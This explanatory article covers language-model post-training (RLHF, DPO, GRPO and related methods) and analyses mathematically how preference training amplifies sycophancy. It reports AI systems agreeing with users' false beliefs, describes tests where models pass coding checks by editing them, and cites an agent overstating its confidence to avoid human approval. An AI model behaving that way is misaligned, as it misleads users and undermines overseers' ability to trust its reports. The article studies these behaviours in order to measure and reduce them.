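# How post-training methods such as RLHF and DPO affect model behaviour beyond capability, and who should choose them

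## What post-training is and what its designers choose

Post-training turns a language model from a text predictor into an assistant. It follows pretraining, in which a developer trains a neural network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a very large body of text, most of it from the web. The developer then trains the resulting base model further on example answers, on judgements about which of two answers is better, and on tasks whose answers a program can check. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) calls these three kinds of training supervised fine-tuning, preference fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

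The best-known form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to make ChatGPT. Since 2023 many developers have used a simpler alternative, direct preference optimisation (DPO), and researchers have published many variants of it.

Post-training has usually used far less computing power than pretraining. By Lambert's account, the Chinese company DeepSeek spent about 147,000 GPU hours on the reinforcement learning for its reasoning model R1, against 2.8 million on pretraining the model underneath, though post-training's share of computing has grown since. Post-training still changes a model a great deal. When the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, released a second version of its small model OLMoE with new post-training and mostly the same pretraining, the average score on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48, which is a gain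 in capability. It is harder to tell whether the choice of post-training method also changes how honest, cooperative and safe a model is, and the answer depends on what the methods do.

### One prompt, from base model to assistant

Lambert gave the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base and to Tülu 3 405B, the Allen Institute's post-trained version of the same model. The base model completed the sentence with George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, a deadline in a gambling law and the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 replied in two sentences that Bush was president and gave the dates of his two terms. Both models had the fact, but only Tülu 3 treated the text as a question, answered it and stopped.

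Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model that habit. Someone writes a good answer to a prompt, and the developer trains the model to reproduce it, using the same next-token objective as in pretraining. The objective counts only the answer's tokens, so the model learns to write answers rather than questions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes this stage for InstructGPT, the OpenAI system that set the pattern for ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts. Tülu 3 used around a million examples, most of them written by other AI models.

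Imitation shows the model one answer per prompt but not what to avoid, so the developer next collects preference data. The fine-tuned model generates several answers to the prompt about 2006. One might be the plain two-sentence reply, and another a longer, warmer one with a wrong date. A labeller marks the better one. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank between four and nine responses (a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs) for each of 33,000 prompts. Their labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so another labeller would have made a fair share of the choices differently. The choices also depend on the instructions labellers receive. The team told them to put helpfulness first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

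### Turning preferences into a reward

No labeller could keep up with a training run that generates a fresh answer at every step. The developer therefore trains another network, the reward model, as a stand-in. It takes a prompt and a response and puts out a single number. To get from choices between pairs to numbers, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, build on it. In shortened notation, the model is:

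$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}} = \sigma(s_1-s_2)$$

Here $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two responses to a prompt $x$, $P$ is the probability that a labeller prefers the first, and $e$ is the constant, about 2.718. The hidden scores assumed to lie behind the labeller's choices are $s_1 = r^*(x,y_1)$ and $s_2 = r^*(x,y_2)$, where $r^*$ is a scoring function. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. $P$ depends only on the difference between the scores. If they are equal, the labeller prefers each response half the time. A response that scores 1 higher is preferred 73% of the time, and one that scores 3 higher is preferred 95% of the time.

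Nobody can observe $r^*$, so the developer fits a reward model $r_\phi$, where $\phi$ are the network's adjustable weights. The developer chooses $\phi$ to minimise the average of $-\log \sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l))$ over the dataset, where $y_w is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. This makes the labellers' recorded choices as probable as possible under the model.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, by Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, identifies two assumptions in RLHF. The first is that a score for each response can replace choices between two responses. The second is that the reward model stays accurate on responses unlike those in its training data.

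Now the assistant itself goes back into training. It receives a prompt, generates a response and gets a score from the reward model, and the algorithm shifts the weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. InstructGPT went through this with 31,000 prompts. The objective, in a shortened form of the one Rafailov and colleagues give, is to make this quantity as large as possible:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big]$$

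- $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, seen as a set of probabilities over possible responses, and $\theta$ is its weights.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the training prompts $x$ and over responses $y$ that the model itself generates.
- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model as it stood after SFT.
- $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. It is zero when the two are identical.
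- $\beta$ is the price of moving. A large $\beta$ keeps the model close to its starting point, and a small one leaves it freer to chase reward.

Developers use the KL penalty because the reward model is reliable only on text that resembles its training data. The penalty also keeps the model from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. The classic algorithm for this stage is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much each update can change the model. PPO needs four large networks at once: the model, the reference model, the reward model, and a value model that estimates how much reward to expect. This is the last stage of the classic recipe, after which the developer can release the model.

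### DPO and its relatives

DPO does without both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. By rewriting the reward in terms of the model that would maximise it, Rafailov and colleagues arrived at a loss that a developer can minimise directly on the preference pairs. It is easiest to read in two steps, with $g(y)$ for the change that training has made to the log probability of a response $y$:

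$$g(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(g(y_w)-g(y_l))\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of preference pairs, and the other symbols are the same as before. The fraction compares the response's probability under the model in training with its probability under the reference model, so $g$ is positive if training has made the response more likely and negative if less likely. The loss falls as $g$ for the chosen response rises relative to $g$ for the rejected one. Each training step pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down, and it pushes harder on pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order.

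A small $\beta$ goes with a large departure from the reference model, just as it does in RLHF. Suppose the model is to match a preference that holds 73% of the time. The expression inside $\sigma$ must then equal 1, so the gap between $g(y_w)$ and $g(y_l)$ must be $1/\beta$. With $\beta = 0.5$, the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one must rise by a factor of about 7. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 22,000, which is less extreme than it looks because the probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

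The other algorithms change one or two parts of this process. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that drops PPO's value model. GRPO generates a group of responses to the same question (64 in that paper) and credits each one by how far its reward is above or below the group's average. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, which trains on single responses labelled good or bad and does not need pairs. A thumbs-up button collects this kind of feedback.

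Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces DPO's loss with a squared error. If labellers always pick the same response, DPO's loss keeps falling as that response's lead over the rejected one grows. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) explains that IPO's loss is lowest when the chosen response's lead exceeds its lead under the reference model by a fixed margin. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) adds a preference term to ordinary SFT, which combines two training stages into one and removes the need for a reference model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) surveys it alongside the others. Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) also drops the reference model. It scores a response by its average log probability per token, which removes a bias related to length, and requires the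 chosen response to outscore the rejected one by a set margin (Meng, Xia and Chen, *SimPO*, 2024).

*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) describes training on automatically checked answers as RLHF with a test in place of the reward model. The reward is 1 if the answer matches the known correct one and 0 if it does not. For the 2006 prompt, a few lines of code could look for Bush's name. The model usually writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers. This training has helped a lot in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. But it doesn't measure taste or manners, and if the reward depends only on correctness, a confident wrong guess scores the same as an admission of ignorance. Bhaskar and colleagues found that open models trained this way on mathematics did worse than standard instruction-tuned models on WildBench, a test built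 from real users' requests.

### What the word "method" hides

When people call RLHF or DPO a method, they are referring to at least six decisions, only one of which is the choice of algorithm. Together, these decisions make up a recipe.

| Decision | What the developer settles | Options in use |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | How feedback turns into changes in the weights | PPO, DPO, GRPO |
| Data | Which prompts and responses the model learns from | Customers' prompts, labellers' prompts, text from other models |
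| Feedback | Who or what judges a response | Paid labellers, another AI model, a program |
| KL penalty | How far the model may move from the reference model | Large β, small β, no penalty |
| Sampling | Where the responses come from | The model itself during training (online), a fixed dataset (offline) |
| Order | Which stages come first and which repeat | SFT before reinforcement learning, or alternating rounds of the two |

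Some of these choices usually go together. PPO normally runs online against a reward model, and DPO normally runs offline on a fixed set of pairs, so each name has come to suggest the whole combination, but the choices can be made separately. Bhaskar and colleagues ran DPO, PPO and GRPO against the same reward model, and drew DPO's pairs from the model's own fresh responses. Ethayarajh and colleagues built an offline version of PPO that used no reward model and no new responses, only a fixed dataset with +1 for every chosen response and −1 for every rejected one. It did as well as DPO on every model they tried except the largest Llama, at 30 billion parameters. Both papers compare PPO with DPO, but the procedures they call "PPO" are quite different.

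The source of feedback can also be chosen separately from the training algorithm. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) describes reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which another model does some or all of the judging. One form is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own outputs using a written list of principles. Judgements from either people or models can train a reward model for PPO or supply preference pairs for DPO. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that InstructGPT had learned the preferences of "mostly our labelers and researchers", not human values in general.

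The order of stages has changed most over the years. Lambert traces it from InstructGPT's single pass (SFT, reward model, reinforcement learning) to Tülu 3, which put SFT and preference training first and finished with a small run of reinforcement learning on checkable answers. DeepSeek R1's training began with SFT of a base model on reasoning examples, followed by a long run of reinforcement learning on checkable problems, a second round of SFT on about 800,000 examples, and a final round of reinforcement learning on a mixture of checkable and preference-based rewards. Several recipes of 2026 can't be described by naming one method, because they train a set of specialist models and then use distillation, in which a single final model learns from the specialists. Kimi K3 used nine specialists, and DeepSeek V4 used more than ten.

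Raheja and Pochhi argue that three choices account for the differences among preference algorithms: which model of preference to assume, how to limit drift from the reference model, and whether to use online or offline data. This is a useful way to sort the algorithms, but it leaves out who judges the responses and what happened to the model in earlier stages. Either could affect the model's behaviour more than the loss function does.

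A comparison of two models shows the effect of the training algorithm only if everything else is the same. If one laboratory's model, trained with PPO using human labels, flatters users less than a rival's model, trained with DPO using labels from an AI judge, the cause could be the algorithm, but it could equally be the labels, the prompts, the value of β or the base model.

It is difficult to compare algorithms while keeping everything else fixed. Meng and colleagues report that careful tuning is crucial for all the offline algorithms, so identical settings can favour one of them by accident. The same symbol can also mean different things in different algorithms. SimPO works well with β between 2.0 and 2.5, but its β only scales the reward and does not set the strength of a KL penalty. A fair test tunes each algorithm separately and with equal effort. If one algorithm runs online and the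 other offline, they learn from different responses even when they share every prompt and label, so the test measures the combined effect of the algorithm and the sampling.

### Behaviour beyond capability

Capability is the range of things a model can do, and behaviour beyond capability is which of those things it does. Researchers can measure at least three kinds of this behaviour.

Honesty covers truthfulness (whether the model's statements are true), calibration (whether its stated confidence matches how often it is right) and sycophancy (agreeing with or giving way to a user despite the facts or the model's own earlier answer). Ouyang and colleagues note that measuring honesty in the strict sense would require comparing a model's output with its beliefs, which they had no way to read, so they measured truthfulness instead. A test for sycophancy can start from the same prompt about 2006.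 The tester asks who was president, gets the right answer, and replies, "I'm fairly sure it was Bill Clinton." The test measures how often the model then changes a right answer to a wrong one. Because the first answer was right, missing information cannot explain the change.

Cooperation here means a model's choices in games where individual and group interests conflict. In a public goods game, four players each hold ten tokens and decide how many to put into a common pot. The organiser doubles the pot and divides it equally among them. Each player gets back only half a token for every token they contribute, so each does best by keeping everything, but all four double their tokens if everyone contributes everything. The share of its tokens that a model contributes is a simple measure of cooperation.

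Safety covers whether a model refuses harmful requests, whether it deceives, and whether it cheats to get reward. To test for cheating, an evaluator can give the model a programming task whose automatic checks contradict the written instructions, so that an honest solution fails the checks. The evaluator then counts how often the model passes anyway, for instance by editing the checks or writing code that recognises them.

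Some changes in these behaviours are intended, and others are side effects. A model that refuses more harmful requests after being trained to refuse them is doing what its developer intended. But if a developer trains a model to give answers that people like and it begins to endorse their mistakes, that is a side effect, because nobody put it in the objective.

The choice of algorithm may change these behaviours, in one direction or the other, even when the rest of the recipe is held fixed. PPO corrects a model on its own responses, including errors that no dataset contains, while standard DPO trains it on a fixed set of other responses. This difference could plausibly produce different habits. If so, switching algorithms should shift honesty or cooperation even when the preference pairs stay the same.

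The rival view is that the data and the reward matter more than the loss function. RLHF and DPO both push a model towards whatever the labellers preferred. If the labellers liked flattery, both will teach the model to flatter, and new labels should change its behaviour more than a new loss function would.

There may also be no general rule. Ethayarajh and colleagues concluded that no single loss is best everywhere and that developers should choose one deliberately instead of by default. They were writing about the quality of responses, but the same could be true of honesty, and a loss could increase honesty in one base model or setting and reduce it in another. Much practical advice depends on which answer is right. If the algorithm matters most, an outside reviewer should ask a developer which one it used. If the data and reward matter most, the reviewer needs the preference pairs and the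 labellers' instructions. If there is no general rule, neither will be enough, and someone has to test each model after training.

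## Why training on preferences changes behaviour nobody asked for

Training a model on preferences can make it agree with users' mistakes, even though nobody training it asks for that. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because it was too sycophantic. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when preference training makes a model more sycophantic and by how much. They begin with an idealised version of RLHF, in which training finds the exact maximum of the objective. Their main result holds for any behaviour, and they use sycophancy as their example.

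### How reward reweights responses

The model that maximises the RLHF objective has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Ideal training multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the response's reward. It then divides by $Z(x)$, the average of that factor over the reference model's responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The resulting model, $\pi^*$, maximizes the objective because, for any model $\pi$, the objective equals $\beta \log Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$. Only the KL term depends on $\pi$, and it is smallest, at zero, when $\pi$ is $\pi^*$.

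Here β is the strength of the KL penalty, but the paper uses β for the inverse of that strength. In the paper, a large β therefore means strong optimisation, and the exponent is β times the reward.

Now take any behaviour, and let $g(y)$ be 1 if a response shows it and 0 if not. Write $w(y)$ for the full multiplier, $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$. The behaviour's rate after training is the average of $g(y)\,w(y)$ over the reference model's responses. Since the multipliers average 1, subtracting the old rate leaves a covariance:

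$$\text{rate after}-\text{rate before}=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(g(y),\,w(y)\big)$$

A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. So a behaviour becomes more common exactly when the reference model's responses that show it have a higher average multiplier than its responses overall. The behaviour doesn't have to cause the high reward. If labellers like warm answers, and warm answers tend to agree with the user, agreement will rise even if no labeller cares about it.

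Other objectives can distort behaviour in a similar way. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent rewarded both for stating its confidence accurately and for acting without human approval. If approval depends on the stated confidence and is worth enough to the agent, its best policy is to overstate its confidence on some tasks.

### A worked example

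Suppose a user asks whether muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising, and says they think it does. The reference model agrees 20% of the time. Every agreeing response scores 1.0, every correcting response scores 0.5, and β is 0.5. The factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is then $e^2$, about 7.39, for agreement and $e^1$, about 2.72, for correction. Its average is 0.2 × 7.39 + 0.8 × 2.72, or 3.65. After training, the model agrees with probability 0.2 × 7.39 / 3.65, or about 40%, so a half-point difference in reward has roughly doubled the rate of agreement.

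A model that starts out agreeing with the error only 1% of the time reaches just 2.7% under the same training. Shapira and colleagues point out that the change is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the starting rate, so the reward has little to amplify in a model that almost never agrees. In a small example, *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) rewarded the model Qwen3-8B for agreeing with planted wrong answers. The model, which had corrected the user in two of the three prompts checked before training, shifted only slowly.

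This protection has limits, as the same calculation shows for other values of β:

| Agreement before training | After, β = 5 | After, β = 0.5 | After, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 40% | 97% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 60% |

The reward gap divided by β determines how strongly training favours the higher-scoring response. If the reward model's scores were all twice as large, a β of 0.5 would have the effect that 0.25 has now. Outsiders therefore learn little about the strength of the training when a developer publishes β without the scale of the rewards.

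Averages can mislead because real scores also vary within each group. Suppose every agreeing response still scores 1.0, but nine in ten corrections score 0 and the tenth, an excellent explanation, scores 5. Corrections still average 0.5. Under weak optimisation (β = 10), agreement rises from 20% to 20.6%. Under strong optimisation (β = 0.5), it falls below 0.1%, because the excellent corrections take nearly all the probability. Shapira and colleagues use a case of this kind to show that the gap between average rewards determines the direction of change only when optimisation is weak, since a few very high scores can reverse it when optimisation is strong.

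### The smallest penalty that stops the rise

If the reward favours agreement, a developer can subtract something from the reward of agreeing responses. Shapira and colleagues looked for the smallest correction that would do. They considered every model that agrees with a false belief no more often than the reference model does, and picked the one closest, in KL divergence, to the model that ordinary RLHF would produce. Exactly one model qualifies, and a developer gets it by running RLHF with this penalty on each agreeing response:

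$$\lambda=\max\Big\{0,\;\beta\log\frac{M_1}{M_0}\Big\}$$

$M_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's agreeing responses, and $M_0$ is the same average over its correcting ones. In the worked example $M_1/M_0$ is $e$, so the penalty is $0.5 \times \ln e = 0.5$. With the penalty, agreeing responses score 0.5, the same as corrections, so the model still agrees 20% of the time after training.

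The penalty doesn't change the relative likelihood of responses within each group. If RLHF makes a clear correction three times as likely as a muddled one, it still does so with the penalty. But the penalty only prevents agreement with the error from increasing. If the reference model agrees with the error 20% of the time, the trained model will too, and a developer who wants a lower rate needs a larger penalty or a better reference model.

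Calculating a separate penalty λ for every prompt would be impractical, so the paper also derives a single penalty for all prompts that contain false beliefs. This keeps average agreement from rising, though agreement on particular prompts can still rise.

Some evidence suggests that penalties of this general kind work. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to detect signs of sycophancy in a reward model's internal activations. They subtracted the probe's score from the reward and tested the result on requests for feedback on 300 poems, in which the user said they liked or disliked the poem. For each request, a language model wrote up to 32 responses, and the highest-scoring one was used as the answer. With the original reward, choosing from more responses made the feedback follow the user's opinion more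 closely. This effect was weaker with the penalised reward. Papadatos and Freedman set the size of the penalty by a rule of thumb and did not train a language model with the penalised reward. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) applies the idea in training, using an agreement penalty as one of several terms in a GRPO reward.

Shapira and colleagues proved that their correction is minimal but did not train a model with it, leaving open how much usefulness it would preserve in practice compared with cruder penalties. The correction also needs a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief. This is hard because users often imply a belief without stating it, and a response can endorse one through what it leaves out. A model trained against a faulty detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

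*One Bias After Another* (2026) tested a linear adjustment to reward models' activations. The adjustment could not reduce agreement with wrong answers without also reducing agreement with right ones or making some other trade-off. Penalising both kinds of agreement would teach a model to disagree even with right answers.

### How raters put the tilt into the reward

The worked example simply assumed a reward tilt of half a point, the amount by which agreeing responses outscore correcting ones. In RLHF, such a tilt comes from the comparisons that raters make. The ones that matter are mixed pairs, in which one response agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. Shapira and colleagues summarise them in a mixed-pair bias statistic:

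$$B(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{mixed pairs}}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1\text{ beats }y_0)}{1-P(y_1\text{ beats }y_0)}\right]$$

Here $y_1$ is the agreeing response, $y_0$ is the correcting one, and the average runs over pairs drawn from the reference model's responses. The expression in brackets is the log odds that raters choose agreement, which is zero for an even split and positive if they lean towards agreement. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters exactly and the reward model has unlimited data and capacity, $B(x)$ equals the average reward tilt. Raters then need to choose the agreeing response only 62% of the time to produce a tilt of 0.5.

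A reward model can score agreement slightly lower than correction on average even when raters prefer agreement in most comparisons. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses each have a 60% chance of beating a correction, while the tenth is crude flattery with only a 1% chance. Agreement wins about 54% of comparisons overall. But the log odds of winning are 0.41 for the ordinary agreeing responses and −4.60 for the flattery, giving a weighted average of about −0.09. The average is negative because the flattery loses by a wide enough margin to outweigh the narrow advantage of the other nine.

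The average determines the outcome only when training changes the model slightly. If the reference model agrees 20% of the time and β is 0.5, the same scores raise agreement to about 34%, because training nearly eliminates crude flattery but makes other agreeing responses more common. The learned reward also reflects raters' preferences less closely when the Bradley-Terry model does not fit them. The paper constructs a case with four responses in which $B(x)$ is 0.32 but the tilt of the best-fitting reward model is −0.07.

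In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether raters favour responses that agree with the user. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data in terms of 23 features, then used those features to predict which response people had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors. But truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen, and no feature changed that probability by more than about 6%.

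More recent evidence also suggests that raters modestly prefer agreeable responses. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, compared chosen and rejected responses in three datasets of human preferences. The share of pairs in which the chosen response was the more agreeable one exceeded the share in which it was the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, 8.6 in votes from the public website Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which sampled raters from five countries. Excluding ties, raters chose the more agreeable response about 59% of the time in the first two datasets. This is close to the 62% in the worked example, but the comparison is loose because much of the preference appeared where the user was right, and agreeing with a correct claim is not sycophancy.

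Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour answers that agree with a user's false belief. Raters may reward an answer for being kind or supportive without sharing the belief, or they may hold the same misconception and choose the answer that matches their own view. The second reason should matter most when people rate answers to their own prompts, because the person who made the mistake then judges whether the answer should correct it. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that this arrangement, which they call author-coupled labelling, produces more sycophantic rewards and models than labelling by independent raters.

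They did not test the conjecture, and the evidence from the three datasets is mixed. In Chatbot Arena, where users judge responses to their own prompts, the preference for the more agreeable response was 23.4 points when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims. It was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, where paid workers judged as if they had written the requests, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment. Yet HH-RLHF has the largest difference overall, and the datasets also vary in their prompts, responses and instructions. A clean test would have the people who wrote the prompts and strangers rate the same responses.

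Independent raters would not solve the whole problem. Sharma and colleagues showed crowd workers a user's misconception with two replies, one that persuasively endorsed it and one that corrected it with an explanation. The workers had not written the prompts and could not look anything up. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to spot.

Shapira and colleagues see their analysis as support for feedback from written rules or from other models, which might avoid raters' biases, though this is not guaranteed. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward model to the preferences of Google's Gemma model, which had judged responses under a written constitution. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the fitted reward still gave it a positive weight.

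### Testing the prediction

To find out how often reward models have this tilt, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' benchmark. In some prompts the user suggests an answer but admits being unsure, and in others the user challenges the model's first answer by asking "Are you sure?" For each prompt, the team generated 64 responses under an instruction to support the user's view and 64 under an instruction to be accurate. They scored all 128 with three open reward models trained on human comparisons, ranging from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

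On roughly 30–40% of prompts, agreeing responses had a higher average score than corrections. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher for the "Are you sure?" challenges. Because corrections scored higher on most prompts, whether training raises sycophancy overall depends on how large the shifts are toward agreement and toward correction.

Two features of the design make the 30–40% figure uncertain. The two instructions produced different styles as well as different answers, so some of the tilt may reflect higher scores for an encouraging tone, as Shapira and colleagues acknowledge. Their prompt templates also include one in which the user suggests the correct answer, and one of their sample prompts asks for the model's favourite colour, so scoring agreement higher on such prompts does not reward error.

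The reward models are also small by current standards. *One Bias After Another* found the same weakness in a wider set of models, including newer ones. Even when they could identify the right answer unaided, all of them favoured a user's wrong suggestion more than 24% of the time, and the worst did so 63% of the time.

Shapira and colleagues next tested whether the tilt predicts behaviour. They used best-of-N selection, which samples N responses from a model and returns the one with the highest reward. This selects for high reward without any training. In the worked example, the selected response agrees whenever at least one of the N responses does, so with four samples agreement rises from 20% to 59%.

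The researchers divided the prompts by the sign of the tilt and ran the selection on a model whose only post-training was SFT. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts with positive tilt and fell on those with negative tilt, as the theory predicts. The design made this outcome likely, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the responses. But the sorting used responses that other models had written to order, while the selection used ordinary responses from a new model, so the result does show that tilt measured on artificial answers carries over to natural ones. A publicly released version of the same model, trained further with PPO, was also more sycophantic than the SFT version. That fits the theory, but comparing two finished models cannot show that the tilt was the cause.

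Bhattacharjee and colleagues come closer to testing this in training. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO, using an AI judge that scored responses against a rubric for one value, such as supportiveness or social harmony. For each of 20 values, they did one run with a rubric that emphasised it and another with a rubric that suppressed it. The instructions for writing the rubrics never mentioned sycophancy, but some rubrics rewarded it anyway. The supportiveness rubric, for example, penalised responses that challenged the user's position. After 10 training steps, inappropriate agreement was 0.34 percentage points higher with the emphasising rubrics than with the suppressing ones. After 1,000 steps the gap was 2.95 points, and the emphasising rubric produced more inappropriate agreement for all 20 values. The team chose these values because they were likely to have this effect, so the experiment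 shows that training amplifies a bias in the reward but not how common such biases are.

The effect can also vary by type of sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found that as Anthropic trained Claude 2 with reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to match its feedback to the user's taste and to repeat the user's mistakes. When they used the same reward model for best-of-N selection on an earlier Claude model, repeated mistakes became less common. This is consistent with the covariance result, because the direction of the effect depends on which responses the starting model produces, but Sharma and colleagues did not measure the covariances.

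The theory also explains only why sycophancy changes during preference training, but most of a model's sycophancy may already be there when that training starts. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) found that preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, and that most of the sycophancy was already there after SFT.

### Why DPO inherits the tilt

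DPO has the same ideal solution as RLHF. As Lovén and colleagues note, it uses the closed form of the best KL-regularised model, the formula for $\pi^*$ above. In the worked example, suppose raters choose the agreeing response 62% of the time, or log odds of 0.5. DPO's loss is lowest when training has shifted the model's log odds of agreement by that amount divided by β. With β at 0.5, the shift is 1, which multiplies the odds of agreement over correction by $e$. The probability of agreement rises from 20% to about 40%, as it does under ideal RLHF.

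A developer who switches from PPO to DPO but keeps the same raters, reference model and β should therefore not expect the tilt to go away. Changing the raters, their instructions or the reward itself would alter the target, and so would some changes of algorithm. The argument does not cover IPO, whose loss has a different optimum, or SimPO, which has no reference model.

RLHF and DPO can produce different models even when they have the same target. Reward models learn from a limited number of comparisons, training stops before it reaches the optimum, and standard DPO doesn't train on new responses from the model as it changes. If the two methods produce different amounts of sycophancy from the same preferences, the cause must lie in these departures from the ideal.

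## Where RLHF and DPO should differ in theory

RLHF and DPO have the same ideal solution only under certain assumptions, and they can differ when any of these fails. The assumptions are easiest to see in the derivation, which is short.

### From one objective to the other

The formula for the ideal model $\pi^*$ gives the model in terms of the reward. Rafailov and colleagues took logarithms and rearranged it to give the reward in terms of the model:

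$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is impractical to compute, but it is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels from the difference in rewards that the Bradley-Terry model uses:

$$P(y_w\text{ beats }y_l)=\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big)$$

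The last step replaces the unknown $\pi^*$ with the model in training, $\pi_\theta$. Minimising the DPO loss means looking for the weights that make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. The quantity $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which is β times the earlier $g(y)$, is the implicit reward and serves as the reward model's score.

The two methods share an optimum if:

- raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model;
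- the comparisons cover the responses that the trained model might give;
- training runs all the way to the optimum;
- the network can represent the ideal model.

The fourth condition is that the model works like a table with a separate entry for every response. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) points out that the derivation assumes this. A real network has far fewer weights than there are possible responses, so it can't change one probability without changing others.

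If the Bradley-Terry assumption fails, both methods do worse, since standard RLHF uses it to fit the reward model. The other failures affect them differently. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) found that the gap between RLHF and DPO depends on which part of the set-up is misspecified, so neither is better in general. However, its experiments used only small models.

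### Both responses can become less likely

Suppose the model gives the chosen and the rejected response a probability of 0.20 each. Before training, DPO's loss on this pair is $-\log\sigma(0)$, or 0.693. Training then lowers the chosen response to 0.10 and the rejected one to 0.01. The chosen response is now 10 times as likely as the rejected one, so at β = 0.1 the loss falls to $-\log\sigma(0.1\times\ln 10)$, about 0.585. The loss would be the same if the chosen response had risen to 0.40 and the rejected one had fallen to 0.04, but in the first case 0.29 of probability has moved to responses nobody rated.

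This happens often. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers that report it. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls it likelihood displacement.

Some of the fall follows mathematically from the fact that developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses before they run DPO. The chosen responses are then typical of what the reference model writes, and the average of $g$ over such responses is minus a KL divergence, so it can't be positive. Any movement away from the reference model therefore makes the chosen responses less likely on average. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found that quality at first improves as their likelihood falls, and declines only when it falls further.

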